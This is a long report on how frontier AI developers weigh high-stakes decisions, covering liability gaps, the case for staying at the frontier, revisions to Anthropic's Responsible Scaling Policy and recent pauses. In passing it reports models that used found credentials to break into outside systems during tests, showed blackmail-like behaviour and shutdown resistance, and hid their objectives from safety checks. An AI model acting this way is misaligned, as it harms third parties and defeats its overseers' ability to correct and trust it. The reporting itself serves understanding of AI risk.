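# How frontier AI developers make high-stakes decisions

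## How the stakes differ from ordinary startup risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google. People who run these companies say their systems could bring cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth. Some also say the systems could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. Yet the companies raise capital, hire staff and compete for customers much as other technology firms do, and Anthropic is only about five years old. This section considers how far the usual thinking about startup risk applies to them.

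A developer faces high-stakes decisions at several points in a model's life, starting with whether to train it. Once the model exists, staff can use it inside the company before any customer has access. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the law might assign responsibility for AI disasters, treats this internal use as a separate hazard. A company may use its best systems for long periods to speed up its own research, with wide permissions and shrinking human oversight, where no regulator can see them.

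A developer must then decide whether to release a model to everyone or in some restricted form. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that it may delay, restrict or drop a release if its tests show a need for more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). A developer may also have to decide whether to sell to a state, and on what terms. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Finally, a developer can pause some or all training, testing or release. At the end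 of November 2026 Sellers reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (*Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, 2026).

Any of these can be a high-risk decision. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, uses that term in *Principles for the AGI Race* for a choice where someone can reasonably argue that one of the options carries some risk of disaster or worse.

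### The ordinary logic of startup risk

Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for shares, expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty startups. Fifteen go bankrupt, four return the $5 million and one returns sixty times that. The fund has turned $100 million into $320 million even though 75% of its investments failed.

Investors in a failed startup can lose no more than they put in, because the legal rule of limited liability stops creditors and injured people from going after shareholders' own property. Since their potential gain has no such limit, they should want founders to take long shots, and will see little merit in giving up growth to avoid a small chance of ruin.

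Other people can tolerate ordinary startup risk only if several conditions hold, and they usually do. The company can repair its mistakes by fixing the software or refunding the customer, and at worst it closes. Failures are mostly independent, so the collapse of a food delivery firm doesn't make the drug company in the same fund much more likely to fail. Investors know from decades of failures roughly how often companies at a given stage go under. The people who stand to lose have mostly agreed to the risk, including investors who signed the papers, employees who took shares in place of salary and early customers who knew the product was new. Ordinary startups do sometimes hurt bystanders, but a bystander can sue, and the damage is usually small enough for the company or its insurer to pay.

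### Where frontier AI departs from it

Frontier AI strains all of these conditions, though some more than others.

The clearest case is harm to bystanders, people who are neither owners nor customers of the company that causes it. Economists call such harm an external cost. There is already a small example. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells stock to the public, that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other parties' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued anything beyond the assigned task.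 That matters for judging the models, but the owners of the systems were still exposed to harm from a test they had no part in.

Some harms would also be permanent. A company cannot recall a model the way it can withdraw a faulty app once somebody has stolen and copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kierans and colleagues stress that this danger begins in development, since a model could escape control or be stolen before any customer has used it. Canceling the launch may then be too late to prevent harm. Human extinction is the most extreme case because nobody would be left to learn from the error, whereas startup failure is tolerable in large part because people can learn from it.

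Diversifying does not help much either. An investor who owns shares in one AI developer and nine supermarket chains would lose all ten investments at once if the worst happened. Even a far smaller accident would probably affect the whole AI industry. Anthropic warned that a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI, including a rival's, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would damage its own business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

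AI risk also lacks a track record. An aviation insurer can count crashes, but there has been no AI catastrophe, so any figure for the chance of one is somebody's judgment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan notes. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on getting models to do what people intend), put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that current models pose a low risk and that the worry is about future systems that help to build ever more capable successors. These figures are insiders' opinions, not measurements, but it would be hard to find another industry in which senior staff give such estimates about their own work.

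The last condition is consent. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist whom Ortutay interviewed, praised American disclosure rules because they let people see the risks and decide whether to take part. Buyers of shares have that choice, but translators whose trade disappears do not, nor do citizens whose government acquires new means of surveillance or countries whose rivals gain a military advantage. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether social and political systems are mature enough to handle it. If that is even roughly right, people who decline to use the product will still be exposed to its risks.

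### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains the fullest account of these dangers that a frontier developer has so far given potential shareholders. Ortutay counted 93 pages of "risk factors" out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, another AI developer that has gone public. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

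Much of the risk section in Anthropic's SEC filing is routine material about competition and staffing. Anthropic begins the unusual part by acknowledging that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with proper safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports this passage and several more specific admissions. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It wrote that autonomous systems might take harmful actions at scale without human involvement, through mistaken objectives or behavior aimed at self-preservation. It also conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them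 before.

In other passages, Mills reports, Anthropic said that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and check the matching safety measures, and that AI models, its own among them, have shown behavior resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist shutdown. Nolan adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives from some safety techniques, so the company's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Claude also writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does an increasing part of its research, including safety research, so a flaw in today's model could be passed on to the next. Beyond accidents and misuse, the company named the concentration of wealth and power, within and between countries, as a risk.

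Readers should infer less from these risk factors than their length suggests. Lawyers include almost anything conceivable because an omission invites a lawsuit, so a danger's presence on the list doesn't indicate how likely it is. Risk factors are also a poor format for describing human extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), written before the filing, remarked on how strange the end of civilization would look as a risk factor. A risk factor is supposed to help a buyer decide what a share is worth, but if humanity dies out, no other investment would have done any better, so a purely financial buyer has little reason to pay less for a share because of that risk.

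Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, observes that the prospectus grew out of the railway manias as a way to tell investors what could go wrong for them. Anthropic's is thorough about job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe, but it treats them only as possible costs to Anthropic and doesn't count the harm its products might do to everyone else. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would cover, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

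The criticism is fair about the form but somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which wrote the document that securities law requires. Several of Chakravorti's examples also have no connection to Anthropic's products, such as the person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. But the usual rules are a weaker defense for Anthropic than for most companies, because it is a public benefit corporation. That legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law also requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people, and Chakravorti finds that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's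 benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come only when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry closely, objects that the company mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treats the control of its models as a fairly ordinary problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The filing's key sentence on existential risk does attribute the worry to unnamed people, and it gives no probability, although the chief executive has given one in public.

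### The judgment-proof problem

Chakravorti complains about what a company writes down, but the same gap also affects what the company has reason to do. A simple example shows how wide the gap can be.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering a release that would create $5 billion of value, all of which the firm would keep, but that has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice the gain. But the firm can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $1 billion. On average, the release would gain the firm $4 billion and lose society as a whole $5 billion.

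Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court orders. Any company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. Suppose a release has value B and probability p of causing a disaster, and the damage D would exceed the firm's worth W. The firm gains by going ahead when B > pW, but society gains only when B > pD. With the numbers above, the firm releases whenever the risk is below 0.5%, but it should release only when the risk is below 0.05%, because above that level the expected harm to society exceeds the benefit.

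| Chance of disaster | Firm's expected loss | Firm's net result from release | Society's expected loss | Society's net result from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | −$5 billion | $100 billion | −$95 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | +$4 billion | $10 billion | −$5 billion |
| 0.04% | $0.4 billion | +$4.6 billion | $4 billion | +$1 billion |

The table implies that a partial safety improvement can do harm. At a 1% risk, the firm withholds the model out of self-interest, and nobody gets hurt. If its safety team then cuts the risk to 0.1%, the firm releases the model, and society is worse off than before the improvement. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "dangerous valley" problem, in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but not safe enough for the deployment to benefit society. Enough further safety work to reach the bottom row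 would solve the problem, but the firm has only a weak financial reason to do it. Cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.04% saves the firm $0.6 billion in expected losses and saves everyone together $6 billion.

The firm in the example is a realistic size. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). A richer firm has more to lose, so it accepts a little less risk. A firm worth $50 billion, facing the same choice, would gain by releasing at any risk below 10%.

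The example is crude. It assumes that the courts would take everything the firm owns. In practice, victims would have to show who caused the harm and that the firm was at fault, and after the worst disasters there might be no working courts, so the real problem is worse than the example suggests. However, executives may care about strangers as well as shareholder value, and a global catastrophe would also affect them and their families. This gives them a reason to be careful that the value of the shares does not reflect, though they are only a few of the billions of people at risk.

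In many industries insurance narrows the gap, since insurers charge more for riskier conduct and can insist on precautions, but it may not do so for frontier AI. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either, as Nolan reports. Insurers can pool the risk of house fires because few houses burn at once, but pooling fails when a single event exceeds the entire pool. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers as pulling back from AI and wants government to help build a proper market.

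Nuclear power is the closest precedent. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability for radiological damage at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues explain that this gets money to victims quickly but does not limit the harm itself. They still think liability law can help. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry was lax. In 1932, a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. Nuclear operators are also liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and the same rule could apply to a developer that lets thieves take a model. Rules like these can make a firm take account of damage only up to the value of everything it owns, which in the example leaves out $9 trillion of damage.

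### Benefits that also go uncounted

The example so far is one-sided because it assumes that the firm keeps the whole value of the release, which companies almost never do. A customer who pays $20 for something worth $200 keeps the difference, and when a laboratory uses an AI model to find a drug, most of the gain goes to patients who never paid the model's developer. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, as quoted by ABC News, that well-managed AI could accelerate science, raise growth rates and bring cures for major diseases within reach. If so, Anthropic would receive only a fraction of that value as revenue.

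If the release is worth only $0.5 billion to the firm but $20 billion to other people, with the same risk and damage as before, the firm compares $0.5 billion with its expected loss of $1 billion and withholds the model. In this case the firm's private incentives make it too cautious, because society would have gained $20.5 billion at an expected cost of $10 billion.

In general, the firm leaves out the benefit to outsiders, E, and the part of the expected damage that it could never pay for, p(D − W). It undervalues the release when E is larger than p(D − W) and overvalues it when E is smaller. With the figures used here, the two are equal when the outside benefit is $9 billion. So the judgment-proof problem does not show that developers are always too bold. For modest harms, lawsuits may even make them too cautious, since a patient whom a model misleads can sue the developer, but a patient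 whom it saves doesn't pay the developer for that benefit.

The answer probably differs by type of model. For an ordinary model with well-understood abilities, p is tiny and the outside benefits probably dominate. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, D is so large that even a small p can outweigh large benefits. Timing also matters, because a benefit that a firm holds back this year may still arrive next year, from the same firm or a rival. But people who die waiting for a treatment will not get it, and some catastrophes would end all later benefits.

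### Absolute and marginal risk

The example also leaves out the rest of the industry. The 0.1% was an absolute risk, the whole risk that a developer's own systems pose, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk those systems add to what the world would face anyway from other developers.

Suppose the disaster in the example is a terrorist attack planned with the model's help, and that in nine cases out of ten the attackers would have done just as well with a rival's product. The absolute risk is still 0.1%, but the marginal risk is 0.01%, so the release adds $1 billion in expected damage instead of $10 billion. That is less than the original gain of $5 billion, so a release that looked harmful to society now looks worthwhile.

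A release could kill the same number of people whether the firm reports its absolute risk or only the risk it adds to that from rivals' models. To calculate the added risk, the firm must estimate what rivals have released or are about to release, how good their safeguards are, and whether they would have acted the same way without its example. It needs none of this information to state its absolute risk. If the release leads rivals to hurry, the added risk is larger than the firm would get by simply subtracting the risk from rivals' models. The added risk can also be negative, when a model does more to protect people from other developers' systems than to endanger them.

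## The case for staying at the frontier as a careful developer

Anthropic's founders started the company on what can be called the participation argument. They believed the company would reduce the overall risk from AI, because its influence would make other developers' models safer. They expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not they built it, and they wanted cautious developers to be among the leaders, where they could study the most capable models, set an example to rivals and inform policy.

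### The argument in Anthropic's terms

The argument starts from Amodei's forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI will arrive, which he calls a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". The main evidence is that AI systems have improved predictably for a decade at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers added computing power and training tasks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that if careful companies declined to build such systems, people would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would get the technology instead.

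Anthropic's case for building frontier AI needs more than the premise that it will be built anyway. It also needs the premise that the size of the danger depends on who builds the systems and how. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how well the developer tests them. The risk that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

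Being at the frontier is supposed to help in three ways, of which research is the most direct. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so safety researchers want access to the newest ones. This is a good reason to give researchers access, but a weaker reason to develop frontier models. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators "employee-like access", and if that works, some of the research could be done without another frontier developer.

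A frontier company can also change what its rivals do. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to explain this to the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

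The remaining benefit of staying at the frontier is a voice in policy. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. If they are, companies' own choices will matter a great deal before governments act, and the companies that first see a danger will be well placed to warn about it.

The best evidence for the Race to the Top is the spread of written safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed. California, New York and the European Union have since required such frameworks by law. So one company's example can spread widely. But a written policy is easy to copy, and we can't tell from its spread how much safer the rivals'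 models became. The hiring story is weaker evidence, because it comes from the chief executive of the company it makes look good.

Amodei concedes that although the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to pull others toward better practices, and so induces them both to race and to adopt those practices. That is a poor trade-off if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's standard of safety is badly inadequate. Amodei also grants that a company in second place can still influence rivals, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for first.

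### What the argument needs to be true

The disagreement is about how much risk a careful company removes and how much it adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe without the company is 5%, all of it from rivals. If the company's research and example cut the rivals' risk to 4%, and its own models add 0.5 percentage points, the total is 4.5%, so the world is safer with the company than without it.

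Now suppose the rivals copy the documents but change little else, and their risk falls by only 0.2 points. The total is then 4.8% plus 0.5%, or 5.3%, so the company has increased the total risk while doing the same work with the same intentions.

| Case | Rivals' risk | Company's own risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not exist | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| Strong influence on rivals | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
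| Weak influence on rivals | 4.8% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Rivals speed up in response | 5.3% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Strong influence, one risky release withheld | 4.1% | 0.3% | 4.4% |

(Adding the two risks is a slight simplification. If they are independent, the second row comes to 4.48%.)

In general, participation lowers the total risk only if the company reduces its rivals' risk by more than it adds itself. Here the break-even point is a reduction of half a percentage point, or a tenth of the rivals' original risk. Nobody has measured the real reduction, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because we can't observe a world without Anthropic, where its founders and staff would have been doing something else, perhaps at a rival. Anthropic may even increase its rivals' risk, as in the fourth row, if a strong new competitor makes everybody hurry.

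The last row shows that the participation argument settles little about particular decisions. If the company withholds one risky model, it removes 0.2 points of its own risk but loses some standing, and its rivals' risk rises by 0.1 points. The total falls to 4.4%, which is better than releasing everything. If the company lost so much influence that its rivals' risk rose by 0.4 points, the total would be 4.7% and release would be safer. So a person can fully accept the participation argument and still think that Anthropic should have held back a given model. The need to stay at the frontier is a reason to release a model only to the extent that withholding it would make the company lose its place there.

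### From if-then promises to version 3.0

A company that reasons this way may be tempted to treat each new model as necessary for staying influential. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was partly meant to guard against this. The September 2023 policy rested on if-then commitments, in which Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would have specified safeguards in place or delay work. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". It described level 2 and the stricter level 3 in detail but left level 4 and beyond largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

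When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it said the policy had succeeded in getting teams to build safeguards by making them a requirement for launch. To meet level 3, for example, researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025.

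The capability thresholds, the stated levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would be a clear public alarm. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to act.

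The higher levels posed a harder problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the revision, Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within about two years. Most people read the old policy as requiring protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except to pause development, possibly for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Williams and Freund note that the policy also gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would bring heavy burdens or a stop.

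Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic justified the change as an answer to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic was now using the participation argument to remove a limit on itself. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic previously started from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place.

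### How the present policy works

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's policy page, as updated on December 2, still listed it as the newest version.

The policy centers on a table that pairs each capability threshold with two sets of safeguards. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, a standard Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. The industry standard requires a "strong argument" that the danger is contained, rather than fixed lists of controls. This is close to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

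The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is clearest for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around, which would probably include security strong enough to resist theft by most states. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing level 3 protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy ideas for detecting and responding to them. The table shows how far the company's plans fall short of what it considers safe, a comparison the old policy didn't offer.

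Anthropic also sets itself public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which it grades but does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026 it aimed to find ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. This took real work, but Anthropic chose both the goal and the test and judged the result itself.

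Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, cover the decisions themselves. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than earlier reports covered. For each danger, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and disclose when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small given rivals' models. The policy requires outside review of these reports in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses eight numbered claims to make its case on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims nobody intended. These include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that known forms of misbehavior would do little expected harm.

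Each report must end its assessment with a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. The policy sets no formula for this decision and no maximum acceptable risk. Two executives could read the same evidence, reach opposite decisions and both comply, as long as they explained their reasoning.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve the report and any resulting plans to train or release models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to protect the company's mission. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on the marginal risk argument, it must also compare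 its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgment, state the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and seek regulation.

In the worked example, this stricter rule would apply to a company that said, "Our models add half a point of risk, but the world is still safer with us in the race." It should, because that argument is easy to abuse and the people making it gain from its conclusion. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they can avoid the extra approval by concluding that the absolute risk is acceptable anyway.

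An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
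- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

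Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation. Suppose three companies are within a few months of each other, two of them careful and one reckless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and one of its competitors is careless. Uncertainty also releases Anthropic from the promises, since each applies only when the evidence is clear or strong, and companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Karnofsky regards the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions and expects it to do little good or harm as written.

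### Was a promise broken?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the predecessor of version 3.0, called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Critics of version 3.0 say Anthropic staff had described the policy to them as a way of tying the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. They say people relied on this, some of them in choosing where to work, and that Anthropic dropped the commitment just as the temptation it was meant to guard against drew near.

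Karnofsky's first answer is that the policy never bound Anthropic that tightly. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned in every version that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Williams and Freund trace how this escape clause widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version covered any case in which another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such cases it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

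This shows that the promise was conditional, but it does not quite answer the charge. Anthropic removed the commitment in advance rather than using the escape clause, and acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and the others race on, "has not yet arisen". Someone who had read the old policy closely, including the escape clause, could reasonably have expected the promise to last until that situation arose. Karnofsky considered waiting, and doesn't think that would obviously have been wrong, but he believed the old rules were already doing harm. In his view, staff could not plan toward achievable goals while the policy pointed them toward unachievable ones, and it was difficult to assess risk honestly when one answer could bring the company to a halt.

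Karnofsky concedes more about appearances, and wishes the original policy had not given so strong an impression of unilateral commitments. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let the impression stand. But they came to view the revision more favorably than they had at first, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. Such honesty is an improvement, but it does not help people who wanted the strong promise and planned around it.

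Critics also have a broader objection, which would apply even if nobody had been misled. They argue that a rule binds nobody if the people it restrains can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Karnofsky largely accepts that the policy cannot bind the company, but argues that it doesn't need to. In his account, such policies were mainly meant to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and spread agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a central aim. The prospect of embarrassment is enough to get safeguards built, because a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will work hard to avoid being seen without it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its weapons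 safeguards so hard to circumvent without such a policy. A rigid promise, however, can force a company to harm itself without helping anyone. Karnofsky thinks that a unilateral pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look deluded and encouraged its rivals. A pause might be right in other circumstances, but those are hard to describe in advance.

Embarrassment probably does work for safeguards that a developer can adopt while staying in business. The weapons classifiers were a burden, but Anthropic could install them and keep selling Claude. An if-then commitment matters most when the safeguard is too burdensome to adopt and the developer can keep its promise only by stopping. The record there is discouraging, because Anthropic changed the promise before it fell due. Williams and Freund worry that developers who modeled their policies on Anthropic's will now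 weaken their own commitments without adding its new disclosures. If Anthropic's example helped to raise standards, it can also help to lower them, which in the worked example would shrink the one number on which the case for participation depends.

### Holding back without a rule

Anthropic's actions since giving up the promise are better evidence of how it behaves than the wording of its policy. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, instead of releasing it publicly. Selected organizations could use it first to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. No capability threshold required this. Version 3.0 had removed the old policy's references to hacking, as Williams and Freund point out, and a revision on April 2 had only clarified that Anthropic might pause development or release in cases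 its competitor commitments did not cover.

Supporters of participation can fairly cite this decision as evidence for their view. If a less careful company had reached the same ability first, it might have sold it to everyone at once, whereas Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start. Critics can reply that defenders needed the head start partly because Anthropic had built the model. Both are right, and the balance depends on how soon a rival would have built something similar. If a rival was only a few months behind, Anthropic added little danger and gave defenders a short but useful period for repairs. But if the gap was two years, Anthropic brought the danger forward by much longer than any head start it gave. A restriction like this also sets a company back less than a pause, since the company can keep using the model and developing its successor.

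In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next system. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

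Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Giving up that time is a greater sacrifice than limiting who can use a finished model, and Anthropic did it less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors might have been expected to object. The decision also weakens the argument that a careful developer can never slow down alone without losing influence. If Anthropic can give up six weeks and keep its influence, supporters of staying at the frontier need to explain why it could not have done so before, or why it cannot give up twelve weeks now.

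Neither decision tested what the company would do if safety required it to fall behind and stay there. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei still regards a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 promise tied a stop to a model's measured abilities and missing safeguards, which outsiders could at least try to check.

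## The case for releasing in steps and slowing down at danger thresholds

OpenAI still promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, it will halt the model's development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February 2026. Below that level, OpenAI prefers to release models in small steps and learn from each release. The small steps are for mistakes that a developer can correct afterwards, and the thresholds cover the rest. OpenAI had to rely on both in the second half of 2026.

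### Learning from use

OpenAI calls the step-by-step approach iterative deployment. The company gives a new model to a small group, watches how the model behaves, fixes what goes wrong and then widens access. The main argument for this approach is that test conditions never quite match real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and gives an example from inside the company.

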